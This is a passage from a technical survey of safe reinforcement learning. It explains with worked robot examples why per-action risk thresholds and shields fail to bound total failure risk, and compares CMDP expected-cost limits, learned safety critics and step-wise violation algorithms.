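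V_h can also guide an agent after failure has become unavoidable. A pure pass-or-fail check treats all actions alike once a car can no longer stop in time, though hitting the wall at 4.5 m/s is better than hitting it at 10 m/s. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), the agent maximises reward only in feasible states, using actions that keep the value at or below zero, and concentrates on recovery outside the feasible region. This is sensible, but the proof by induction no longer covers an agent that has left the set. Errors in a learned V_h can cause the agent to leave it without warning. If the network classes a 24 m gap as sufficient at 10 m/s when the car needs more room to stop, the check will pass an action that leads to a crash.

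### Training the policy to respect the limit

Some methods build the limit into training instead of using a separate check. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) turns a limit on the highest cost in a run into a limit on a sum. It tracks the highest cost so far and, when a step exceeds it, adds the excess to the sum. By the end of the run, the sum equals the highest cost, so existing methods for limiting expected totals apply.

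The guarantee holds only in expectation, and according to the paper, violations remain possible in deployment. How serious this is depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is speed near people and the limit is 1 m/s, the guarantee allows a robot to reach 0.5 m/s in half its shifts and 1.5 m/s in the other half. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected value of the highest cost in a run is the probability that the run contains a collision. A method designed for a per-step limit then directly limits cumulative risk.

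Another group of methods puts a price on unsafe behaviour. In an ordinary CMDP, a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how much reward a unit of cost must outweigh, and training raises it while costs are above the limit. A state-wise limit needs a separate price for every state, so a neural network has to supply them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* addresses the instability this causes. When the network raises the price near one obstacle, it also changes prices in neighbouring states, and the policy swings between recklessness and excessive caution. The proposed method first computes a target price for each sampled state,

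new price = max{0, old price + ρ F(s)},

where F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violations and ρ sets the size of the correction. It then fits the network to these targets. An extra penalty on the square of the violation acts at once, while the prices are still catching up.

On eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, the method had the best combination of reward and cost among the algorithms compared. The network also learned to raise the penalty around an obstacle as the agent moves faster, much like a braking distance. But the results are average costs per episode, which do not show how many episodes were free of violations. The convergence proof assumes exact function approximation and a convexity property that neural-network policies may not have, and it covers only the final policy, not the policies used during training.

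The experiments also use the limit F(s) ≤ 0.1 instead of the strict F(s) ≤ 0, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. This tolerance lets small per-step risks accumulate again. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at every step has an F of about 0.1. It therefore meets the relaxed limit, but its chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 63%.

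### When noise rules out certainty

Random disturbances alone do not rule out zero risk. If the floor is sometimes wet and the brakes deliver anything between 1.5 and 2 m/s², the car may need up to 33.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, instead of 25 m. The recoverable set is smaller but not empty, and the one-step check still works because it depends only on which next states are possible, not on how probable they are. Shi and colleagues use this in their algorithm, which works backwards from the end of the run to find the states that can be kept safe. The algorithm requires advance knowledge of which next states each action can produce, and one known safe way through the run to start from. They point out that if every state can eventually lead to every other, no algorithm can avoid the unsafe ones.

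If the disturbance is normally distributed, every step carries a nonzero probability of leaving any given bounded set, whatever the agent does, as with the robot that has to stay near the centre of its aisle. No bounded set is invariant, so the elimination procedure deletes every state in its first round.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that classical reachability analysis assumes deterministic environments. For random environments, the paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with an estimate between 0 and 1. Stochastic barrier functions similarly certify that the probability of leaving a set is small rather than zero. The classical zero-risk shield, by contrast, blocks any action with even a tiny probability of later failure. Heck and colleagues observe that absolute safety is often unattainable, and that such a shield may then block most actions.

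A rule that keeps the failure probability at its minimum is a poor substitute when that minimum is above zero. For the aisle robot, the lowest achievable risk over a shift of 1,000 steps is about 0.06%, and the robot achieves it only by aiming for the exact centre at every step, so the rule allows no other action. In an endless run, the robot is certain to leave the aisle from every state whatever it does, so the rule allows every action. A designer who wants the robot to do useful work has to accept a stated risk above the minimum. For any such threshold between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state example in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

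## Why does a risk threshold on each action not cap the total?

When some risk is unavoidable, a designer can still rule out actions that are much more dangerous than the safest one available. This is limit (d), with the assumed continuation π′ set to the safest possible behaviour. It covers risk over the whole future, unlike the car's one-second check, but an agent can pass it at every step and still run a total risk well above the threshold.

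### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a shield of this type, the δ-shield. For each state s and action a, they calculate Q(s, a), the lowest probability of eventual failure that any later behaviour could achieve after that action. They use a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in a finite model. The shield allows the action if

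δ · Q(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a*),

where a* is the safest action in s and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as dangerous as the safest one. The test is relative because in some states every action carries a large risk. A fixed ceiling could leave the agent with nothing to do there, while the safest action always passes a comparison with itself.

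Jansen and colleagues tested the shield, which looked ten steps ahead, on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse with forklifts. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% with the shield and 4% without it. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won almost no games with or without the shield. Ten steps was too short a horizon for the shield to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

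These improvements are large, but they do not limit total risk. Jansen and colleagues explain that Q(s, a) is accurate only if every later choice is the safest one. The shield does not require that, so a sequence of bad choices may still lead to failure with high probability.

### Two shortcuts

Heck and colleagues give a three-state example, which can be pictured as a robot that can take two shortcuts, one after the other, before it reaches a crossing it cannot avoid. The two shortcuts and the crossing each carry a 10% chance of a collision, and the detours around the shortcuts carry none. The designer accepts a total risk of 20%.

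| First choice | Second choice | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 0.1 |
| shortcut | detour | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| detour | shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

At the first shortcut, the check assumes that the robot will take the detour next, so it calculates a collision risk of 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.2. If the robot gets through, the check no longer counts the risk of the first shortcut. The second shortcut therefore also scores 0.19 and passes. A robot that takes both has a 27.1% chance of a collision.

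Adjusting δ does not help, because no value allows exactly one shortcut. In both places the safest action scores 0.1 and the shortcut 0.19, a ratio of about 0.53, so the shield allows both shortcuts if δ is at most that ratio and blocks both if it is higher. To allow only one, the shield's decision would have to depend on whether the robot has already taken the first, but the δ-shield uses only the present state.

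More shortcuts raise the total risk. With ten in a row before the crossing, each still scores 0.19 when the robot reaches it, but a robot that takes them all has a 69% chance of a collision. In the worst case, limit (d) with the safest continuation is no stronger than the hazard limit (b). If every step offers a harmless action and a risky one that fails immediately with probability ε, the risky action scores exactly ε, and an agent that takes it T times has a run-level risk of 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

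### Excess risks add up

A short calculation shows where the additional risk comes from. As before, let V(s) be the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from state s, with V = 1 once the agent has failed. Q(s, a) is then the average of V over the states that may follow the action. The excess risk of the action is

e(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is zero for the safest action and positive for any action that raises the lowest achievable risk. Over one step, V therefore changes on average by the excess risk of the action:

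E[V(sₜ₊₁) | hₜ, aₜ] = V(sₜ) + e(sₜ, aₜ).

Adding this up over a run of T steps and averaging over everything that might happen gives

E[V(s_T)] = V(s₀) + E[e(s₀, a₀) + … + e(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)].

When the run is over, V is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not, so the left-hand side is the probability of failure:

**P(failure) = lowest achievable risk + expected sum of excess risks.**

For the robot that takes both shortcuts, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.09. The second also has an excess risk of 0.09, but the robot reaches it only 90% of the time. The total is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.271, as in the table.

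The identity also holds for endless runs. V(s_T) never exceeds the probability that the agent will eventually fail under its own policy, given the history so far. In runs that never fail, that probability tends to zero, so V(s_T) does too.

A threshold on each action limits how much excess risk that action can add to the total, but not how many risky actions the agent can take. If each action's excess risk is at most η, an agent that takes an average of n risky actions can have a total risk up to nη above the lowest achievable risk.

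A relative threshold has a further weakness because it compares each action with the safest one available, which can itself become more dangerous as the agent moves. Suppose a robot drives into a hall that fills up with people, and the risk of turning back, its safest action, starts at 0.001 and doubles with every step. Driving on is always exactly twice as risky as turning back now, so a threshold of δ = 0.5 always allows it. After nine steps, even turning back carries a 51% chance of a collision. A fixed ceiling of 0.2 would have stopped the robot after seven steps, when the risk of turning back was 0.128. The relative test can even let a single action break the total limit. If the safest action carries a risk of 0.2 and another carries 0.28, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second, even if the designer has set a total limit of 20%.

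Jansen and colleagues also consider the opposite assumption, that the agent will make the most dangerous choices from then on. A threshold on the risk calculated this way does bound the total. The first shortcut scores 0.271, so the check blocks it, while the detour scores 0.19 and passes. The robot may then take the second shortcut, for a total risk of 0.19. But the check also stops a robot that would have taken only the first shortcut, which has the same total risk of 0.19. And if the limit were 15%, even the first detour would fail, since the robot might take the second shortcut afterwards. No action would pass, although the robot could get through with a risk of 10%. Jansen and colleagues mention that the agent may run out of permitted actions and that the shield may become too restrictive.

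### Why no shield can avoid the dilemma

A shield is safe if it keeps every policy within the total risk limit, and maximally permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already meets that limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues have an example in which no shield is both, so a better formula cannot remove the conflict between safety and permissiveness.

For the proof, suppose a lift takes the robot to the left or right aisle with equal probability. In each aisle, the robot can drive slowly, which is harmless, or fast, which always ends in a collision. The total probability of a collision must not exceed 50%.

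A robot that drives fast in the left aisle and slowly in the right one has a risk of exactly 50%. It is safe, so the shield must let it drive fast on the left. A robot that does the reverse is also safe, so the shield must let it drive fast on the right. A third robot drives fast in both aisles. Whichever aisle it ends up in, the shield receives the same history and proposed action as it did from the robot that was allowed to drive fast there, so it must allow fast driving again. The third robot therefore always crashes.

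The argument extends to any other limit Δ between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of Δ/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. Suppose the robot reaches each aisle with probability x, has a collision on the way with probability Δ − x, and otherwise finishes safely. Fast driving in one aisle brings the total to exactly Δ, and fast driving in both brings it to Δ + x. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because fast driving in either aisle alone breaks the limit.

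More computing power would not help the shield, because it has data from only one run, while the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done in the aisle it did not enter. Someone with access to the whole policy could calculate its probability of failure, but Heck and colleagues define a shield as a component that receives only the history and the proposed choice.

### Guessing what the agent would have done elsewhere

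A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the branches it does not observe. Heck and colleagues work out the two extremes.

The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have made the safest choices everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the excess risks on the path so far, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, and blocks any action that would push this total above Δ − V(s₀). For the robot with the shortcuts, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.081, so the shield blocks it and keeps the risk at 0.19.

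This works because the robot has only one path on which it survives. In either of the two aisles, driving fast uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole allowance. The shield allows it in both, and the robot always crashes. With a hundred equally likely aisles, driving fast in any one would use only 0.01, so a 1% limit would permit a robot that crashes in every aisle.

The optimistic shield is still guaranteed never to interfere with a safe policy. This follows from the excess-risk identity because no term in the sum is negative, so one path's contribution cannot exceed the total.

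The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It starts from the highest risk any policy could have, 0.271 for the shortcuts, and allows a risky choice only if the agent's behaviour so far has brought this worst case within the limit. The first shortcut leaves the worst case at 0.271, so the shield blocks it. The detour lowers it to 0.19, after which the robot may take the second shortcut. If the robot proposes to choose between the shortcut and the detour by tossing a fair coin, the worst case is 0.2305, and the pessimistic shield blocks this too. The optimistic shield would allow the coin toss, which has an excess risk of only 0.045.

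The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it is often stricter than necessary. It forbids fast driving in both aisles, although fast driving in one of them would be acceptable. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield permits fast driving only on the left, and another only on the right. Others permit some on both sides, such as a shield that lets the robot drive fast with a probability of up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. All of these shields keep the total risk at 50% or less, and none is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to choose how to divide the risk between the aisles.

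### Merging and updating safe shields

That choice makes safe shields awkward to combine. Suppose one team approves a shield that allows fast driving in the left aisle, and another approves one that allows it in the right aisle. Each shield is safe on its own, but if a merged shield allows every action that either one allows, the robot can drive fast in both aisles, and the worst-case risk is 100%.

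Heck and colleagues therefore build their shields one exception at a time, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They go through a log of situations and proposed choices, adding an exception only if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the total limit. The result depends on the order of the log, so if a left-aisle entry comes first, allowing fast driving on the left uses up the whole risk allowance and leaves none for the right aisle.

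The shield can also learn while the agent works, as long as it updates between runs. The first time the agent proposes a risky choice, the shield blocks it. After the run, the shield adds the choice if there is room, and allows it from the next run on.

Updating the shield after every step is unsafe, even if the shield passes the safety test after each update, although it would let the agent use a new exception immediately. Suppose the shield starts with no exceptions and the lift takes the robot to the left aisle. The robot proposes to drive fast. An exception for the left aisle would keep the worst case at 50%, so the shield adds it and lets the robot go. Had the lift gone to the right, the shield would likewise have added an exception for the right aisle. The shield never contains more than one exception, but the robot crashes whichever aisle it reaches. Updating only between runs fixes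 the shield before the coin toss, so only one aisle can have the exception.

### How the shields perform

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated problems. One is a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two are drone deliveries of different sizes, and the last is a power-management task in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The smallest model has 15 states and the largest about 87,000. They tested three agents on each problem: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They also used three limits on total risk for each problem, which gave 36 combinations.

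For most shields, a model checker calculated the exact failure probability. The optimistic shield and the one that learns between runs had to be simulated, in three batches of a million steps each. Heck and colleagues also measured what share of the agent's proposed choices each shield allowed. All four problems have a perfectly safe policy.

This makes the original δ-shield very strict. If the safest action has a risk of zero, nothing with a positive risk can pass a comparison of ratios, so the shield behaves exactly like the classical zero-risk shield. Heck and colleagues therefore added a variant that limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. The results for the greedy agent in power management show how such an additive δ-shield can fail:

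| Total limit | No shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.097 |

The additive δ-shield allowed every choice the agent proposed. The lowest achievable risk here is zero, so all of the 0.479 is excess risk, but no single choice added enough to trigger the shield. The shield built from a log met all three limits while allowing 79% to 91% of the choices. The classical shield allowed 77%, with no failures.

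The failure probability under the additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. Heck and colleagues observe that on many problems it acted either like no shield or like the classical shield, as in the example with the two shortcuts. But it sometimes did better. For the greedy agent in the larger drone problem with a limit of 0.2, it allowed 92% of choices at a risk of 0.139, while the shield built from a log allowed 74% at a risk of 0.2. A threshold can suit a particular agent and problem well, but the designer has to calculate the total risk to find out whether it does.

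The two extreme shields performed as the theory suggests. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one. Under the optimistic shield, the random agent in the corridor had a failure rate of about 73%, despite a limit of 5%. The optimistic shield appears to do better in power management, where the greedy agent's failure rate was about 16%, but it allowed practically every choice there too. The lower rate may be due to the simulated episodes ending after 50 steps.

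The safe, permissive shields need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, but they are fast enough for many uses. Even on the largest problem, the version that learns between runs handled about 900 decisions per second. The main obstacle is that all these shields require a complete model of the environment, including its probabilities.

### Thresholds based on the agent's own behaviour

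The risk figure can be calculated for the agent's own policy π instead of the safest continuation. Let Q^π(s, a) be the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. At the first step of a run, this is the risk for the whole run, so a threshold on it takes the risks of later steps into account. A robot whose policy is to take both shortcuts scores 0.271 at the first one, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2. If it takes the detour there instead, the second shortcut scores 0.19 and passes.

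However, the figure is correct only for the policy it describes. Suppose engineers estimate it while the robot always takes the second detour, so the first shortcut scores 0.19. Further training then teaches the robot to save time by also taking the second shortcut, which scores 0.19 too. If nobody updates the estimate for the first shortcut, both shortcuts pass and the total is again 0.271, the same error as with the δ-shield.

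This matters for learned safety critics, which estimate the risk of each action. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains one on an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as making a legged robot walk slowly. On the harder task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed it, the agent takes the least risky one.

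A critic trained on all past data would overestimate risk, because even a cautious action looks dangerous if a poorly trained early policy took over afterwards. The critic is therefore trained on data from policies that already obey the threshold. But training on the harder task updates the policy and leaves the critic unchanged, so the critic's estimates may no longer describe what the agent does.

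Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays below the threshold, under four assumptions that they do not make in their experiments. One is that the critic is exact. Another is that any action that can cause failure at the next step does so with probability above the threshold. This assumption rules out small risks that could add up, and, apart from the effect of discounting, the check discards every action that can cause immediate failure. The robot with the shortcuts violates the assumption because its risks are 10% each, below the 20% threshold.

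Discounting is a separate problem because it lowers the risk score of distant failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps scores only 0.005. Its score does not exceed a threshold of 0.05 until the failure is 28 steps away, when it may be too late to prevent.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which uses a separate recovery policy, comes closer to a correct estimate of risk over a whole run. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic to estimate the risk of the task and recovery policies combined, since the robot executes both, and keep updating it as the policies change. Their formal constraint applies to the first action of an episode. They point out that, without discounting, the critic's score for that action equals the probability that the episode contains a violation. An exact critic would therefore give a valid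 bound whenever the first proposed action is within the risk threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts, and its own risk may exceed the threshold. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

A later variant, *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trains the critic to convergence first, then the recovery policy, then the task policy. If the behaviour that produced the critic's data was more reckless than the final agent, its risk scores are too high and the agent is only overcautious. Data from more careful behaviour makes the scores too low, and risks can then accumulate as they do under a δ-shield.

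Experiments show that learned critics reduce failures, but they don't show that the threshold bounds them. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot fell in about 5% of cases while learning to walk faster, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, a threshold of 0.05 made the agent go around the pits, while 0.2 made it cross the bridge. The threshold therefore affects how much risk the agent takes, but they tuned it together with the discount factor for good performance on the easier task, so its value is a poor guide to the failure rate.

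Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times better on the robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The researchers find this encouraging because the switch to the recovery policy could also be used to call a human supervisor. But it also means that the critic had often detected the danger by then, and the recovery policy could not prevent the violation.

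## Does a limit on expected total cost do better?

An ordinary CMDP requires the expected total cost of a run, E[C], to be at most β. Risky actions that pass a δ-shield one at a time all add to this total. The robot that takes both shortcuts has an expected 0.271 collisions per run, so a limit of 0.2 rules out its policy. Whether such a limit bounds run-level risk in general depends on what the cost counts, how large β is, and whether later costs count in full.

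### How training enforces the limit

Many algorithms for CMDPs use the Lagrange multiplier λ as a price on cost, and the agent maximises

E[total reward] − λ (E[C] − β).

After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

new λ = max{0, λ + η (E[C] − β)},

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for each shelf it delivers and may average ten close passes per shift. At a price of 3 it averages 15 close passes. With η = 0.1, the price rises to 3.5 shelves per close pass, and it keeps rising until the average falls to ten. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, show that at any given price the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, so standard algorithms can solve it. Designers can also fix the price by hand, but Chen, Subramanian and Paternain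 (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes slow tuning for each new problem.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, controls the cost of each update instead. It uses data from the present policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the limit. The estimates are reliable only near the present policy, so CPO also sets a maximum D on how far the policy may move in one update. According to Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after an update is at most

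limit + √(2D) · γη / (1 − γ)²,

where η now stands for the highest probability, over all states, that the new policy's next step is unsafe. With D = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the second term is about 1,400, although a discounted count of unsafe steps can never exceed 100. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take a D of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which would leave the policy almost unchanged. CPO may do far better than this worst case, but at such settings the theorem does not keep an update within the limit.

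### What an average permits

An algorithm that meets the limit exactly still controls only the average cost across runs. Robots A and B had the same average, but their run-level risks were 100% and 1%. If the cost counts unsafe steps, a limit of 1 or more does not bound run-level risk, because every run could include one unsafe step without the average exceeding the limit.

Experiments often use much larger limits. Shen, Jiang and colleagues trained agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with limits on expected cost between about 60 and 180 per episode. If each unit of cost is one unsafe step, the strictest limit allows about 60 unsafe steps in every episode. Such limits let researchers compare algorithms' rewards at the same average cost, but they give little information about how often an episode is free of violations.

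A small enough limit does bound run-level risk, by Markov's inequality. Every run with k or more unsafe steps contributes at least k to the total, so

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

With k = 1, this gives the same bound as Boole's inequality, so an expected total of at most Δ keeps run-level risk within Δ. A larger limit still bounds the probability of very bad runs. If the robot averages ten close passes per shift, at most 10% of shifts can have 100 or more.

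The inequality also applies when one total combines harms of different severity. If a close pass has a cost of 1 and a collision has a cost of 1,000, a limit of 10 on the expected total keeps the probability of a collision at or below 1%. But the limit also lets the robot trade one harm for the other. If the robot cuts its close passes from ten per shift to none, it can collide with someone on one shift in a hundred and still meet the limit.

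The conversion is still conservative when unsafe steps come in groups, but a designer can avoid this by counting only the first unsafe step in each run. The expected total then equals the probability that a run contains an unsafe step, but the agent has to keep track of whether one has already occurred.

### What the conservative limit costs in reward

Chen and colleagues work out how much reward a designer loses by limiting the expected number of unsafe states instead of run-level risk. A run of T steps visits T + 1 states, including the first. The two kinds of limit are related as follows:

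expected unsafe states ≤ Δ ⇒ run-level risk ≤ Δ ⇒ expected unsafe states ≤ Δ(T + 1).

The first implication follows from Markov's inequality. The second holds because a failed run has at most T + 1 unsafe states. The highest reward a policy can earn under the run-level risk limit, R_risk, therefore lies between the highest rewards under the two limits on expected unsafe states. For a target of 1% over 1,000 steps, those two limits are 0.01 and about 10.

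Let R_exp be the highest reward under the strict limit, and λ the Lagrange multiplier there, which gives the value of slightly loosening it. Chen and colleagues measure cost as the average share of unsafe states, so moving from the strict limit to the loose one raises the allowed share from Δ/(T + 1) to Δ. In a CMDP, each further loosening is worth no more than the one before, so the whole change is worth at most its size times the initial price:

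R_exp ≤ R_risk ≤ R_exp + λΔT/(T + 1).

For long runs, the loss is therefore at most about λΔ. This loss tends to be small when the target is strict, but λ depends on Δ and can be large if safety is hard to achieve. The theorem assumes that the agent can represent every policy. For neural networks, the upper bound needs an added error term, which shrinks as the network grows.

Designers accept this loss because expected costs are easier to train on. An algorithm needs to know how a change in the policy affects the constraint, and expected costs have a standard formula for this. Chen and colleagues provide a formula for run-level risk. In its basic version, an action gets credit for safety only if the entire run is safe, so a failed run contributes nothing to the safety part of the update. A second version uses an estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards, which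 lets the algorithm learn from the safe part of a run that later fails and makes the updates less noisy.

They tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander whose speed had to stay below a limit throughout its descent, with a target of 95% safe landings. Over ten training runs, with 200 test landings each, 84.3% of landings were safe without a constraint and 89.0% with a constraint on expected cost. The basic version of the run-level method reached 93.3%, and the second version reached 95.3%, the only result to meet the target. If the expected-cost method applied the 95% to the average share of safe steps, it allowed an average of 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step landing, so it is unsurprising that fewer than 95% of its landings were safe.

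On a Safety Gym task with a simulated car, the run-level constraint achieved a safety score of 99.1% and a reward of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for the expected-cost constraint. Chen and colleagues report the expected-cost constraint's safety score as 89.38 ± 29.81. If 29.81 is a standard deviation, almost all the scores must have been near 0 or near 100, because the highest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 100 with that mean is 30.8.

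However, a limit on run-level risk also applies only to the average over runs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit may have to choose randomly between two actions, with set probabilities. In their example, a point has to reach a goal with at most a 17% chance of entering a dangerous region on the way. The best deterministic policy they found goes around the danger, for a mean reward of 0.87. The randomized policy sometimes cuts through the middle instead and earns 1.83 with the same overall risk. The direct route alone has a risk above roughly 22%, so the policy exceeds the limit on some runs and offsets this by taking a more cautious detour on others. They also prove that randomized policies can be optimal under expected-cost limits.

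### Late failures under discounting

Many CMDPs limit a discounted total, in which a failure at step t counts only γᵗ. If the expected discounted number of failures is at most d, the failure at step t alone contributes γᵗP(Fₜ) to it, so

P(Fₜ) ≤ d/γᵗ.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound is 2.7% at step 100 and 20% at step 300, and it passes 100% at step 459. A robot that is safe until step 500 and then certain to hit someone has a discounted cost of only 0.0066, which is within the limit of 0.01.

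In a run of T steps, every failure has a weight of at least γᵀ, so the run-level risk is at most d/γᵀ. The designer can therefore guarantee a risk of at most Δ by setting d = Δγᵀ. For a 1% target over 1,000 steps, the limit is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ with γ = 0.99 and 0.0037 with γ = 0.999.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this idea to turn a discounted constraint into a guarantee up to a chosen time T. (The constraint level printed in their proposition appears to contain a misprint, since the argument requires discounted unsafe time of at most Δγᵀ.) To ensure that the constraint can be met, they assume that some policy's probability of ever failing is at most γᵀ(1 − γ)Δ, which is about four in a billion in the example with γ = 0.99. No such policy exists if failure is certain in an endless run, which can happen when noise is unbounded, as in the aisle robot example.

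Shen, Jiang and colleagues seek a guarantee that doesn't require a smaller limit. They consider an agent that must stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − Δ whenever its current state is safe. They prove that limiting the expected discounted number of violations over an infinite horizon to Δ is sufficient if γ is large enough and T is small enough. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any violation within T steps is at most the expected undiscounted number of violations in those steps. Discounting reduces this number, but the limit also counts violations after step T, which can offset the reduction.

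The proof assumes that some violations are always expected after step T. This is false for a robot that can fail only at step 100. With γ = 0.99, a 2.7% chance of failure at that step has a discounted cost of 1%, so the robot meets a 1% limit even though its risk over 100 steps is 2.7%. Shen, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show how to choose γ for a given T, and they recommend a value close to 1. In their Safety Gym tests, the probability of a violation rose with expected cost, and at the same expected cost it was higher for longer windows.

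### Violations during learning

The bounds so far apply to a finished policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues distinguish learning a safe policy from staying safe while learning it, because people near a robot in training are exposed to every policy it tries.

One way to measure violations during training is to subtract the budget from each episode's expected cost and add up the differences. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that this measure is flawed because a safe episode can offset a harmful one, a problem known as error cancellation. With a budget of ten close passes per episode, a robot that alternates between a policy averaging none and one averaging 20 has a cumulative violation of zero. Training with Lagrange multipliers can produce such swings, since a high multiplier makes the agent cautious,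 its caution lowers the multiplier, and the low multiplier makes it reckless again.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for their training method also averages over policies. In the long run, the policies the method produces have an average safety probability of at least 1 − Δ. With a target of 95%, half of them could have a safety probability of 100% and the other half only 90%.

A stricter measure, hard violation, adds up only the positive differences. The alternating robot then has a violation of 10 in every second episode, or 5,000 over 1,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues go further and require every policy used in training to stay within budget. Their algorithm, DOPE+, meets this requirement with high probability by using only policies whose deliberately overestimated cost fits the budget. The overestimate includes margins for uncertainty about the costs and about where actions lead, and these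 margins shrink as data accumulate.

At the start, the margins are too large for the algorithm to approve anything new, so DOPE+ needs a known baseline policy with an expected cost β₀ below the budget β. The price of this caution appears in the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with the best permitted policy. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret grows at most in proportion to

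H^2.5 · S√(AK) / (β − β₀),

apart from logarithmic factors. If the baseline uses up nearly the whole budget, the bound becomes very large. DOPE+ prevents safe episodes from offsetting harmful ones, but its constraint still applies to the expected cost of an episode.

### Step-wise violation

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, rule out offsets within an episode as well. They give each state s a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and call it unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold τ. The step-wise violation is the sum of the excesses over all steps of all episodes:

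Σ max{0, c(sₜ) − τ}.

Suppose the cost is the robot's speed near people as a share of its top speed, and τ is 0.5. A robot that spends 800 steps at 0.4 and 200 steps at 0.9 has an average cost of exactly 0.5. Its step-wise violation is still 200 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 80, because the slow steps don't offset the fast ones.

Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts with no known safe action and treats every state and action as safe, so the agent has to enter some unsafe states to discover that they are unsafe. It uses the lowest plausible estimate of each state's cost and keeps a list of the next states it has seen each action produce. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states it believes unsafe to find those where every action might eventually lead to an unsafe state, much like the elimination that finds recoverable states. It then chooses the most rewarding policy among those that appear to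 avoid all of these states. The only safety assumption is that some policy can avoid all unsafe states from the starting point.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to costs that depend on the action and the time as well as the state, with the same assumption about the starting point. The table compares the worst-case bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds for both step-wise algorithms hold with high probability.

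| Algorithm | What must stay within a limit | What it needs | Violation over K episodes | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | expected cost of each episode | a known safe policy | 0 | H^2.5 · S√(AK) / (β − β₀) |
| SUCBVI (Xiong and colleagues) | cost of each state | existence of a safe policy | √(SHK) + S²AH² | √(H³SAK) |
| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | mean cost of each action | existence of a safe policy | H√(SAK) + S²AH² | S√(AH³K) + S²AH² |

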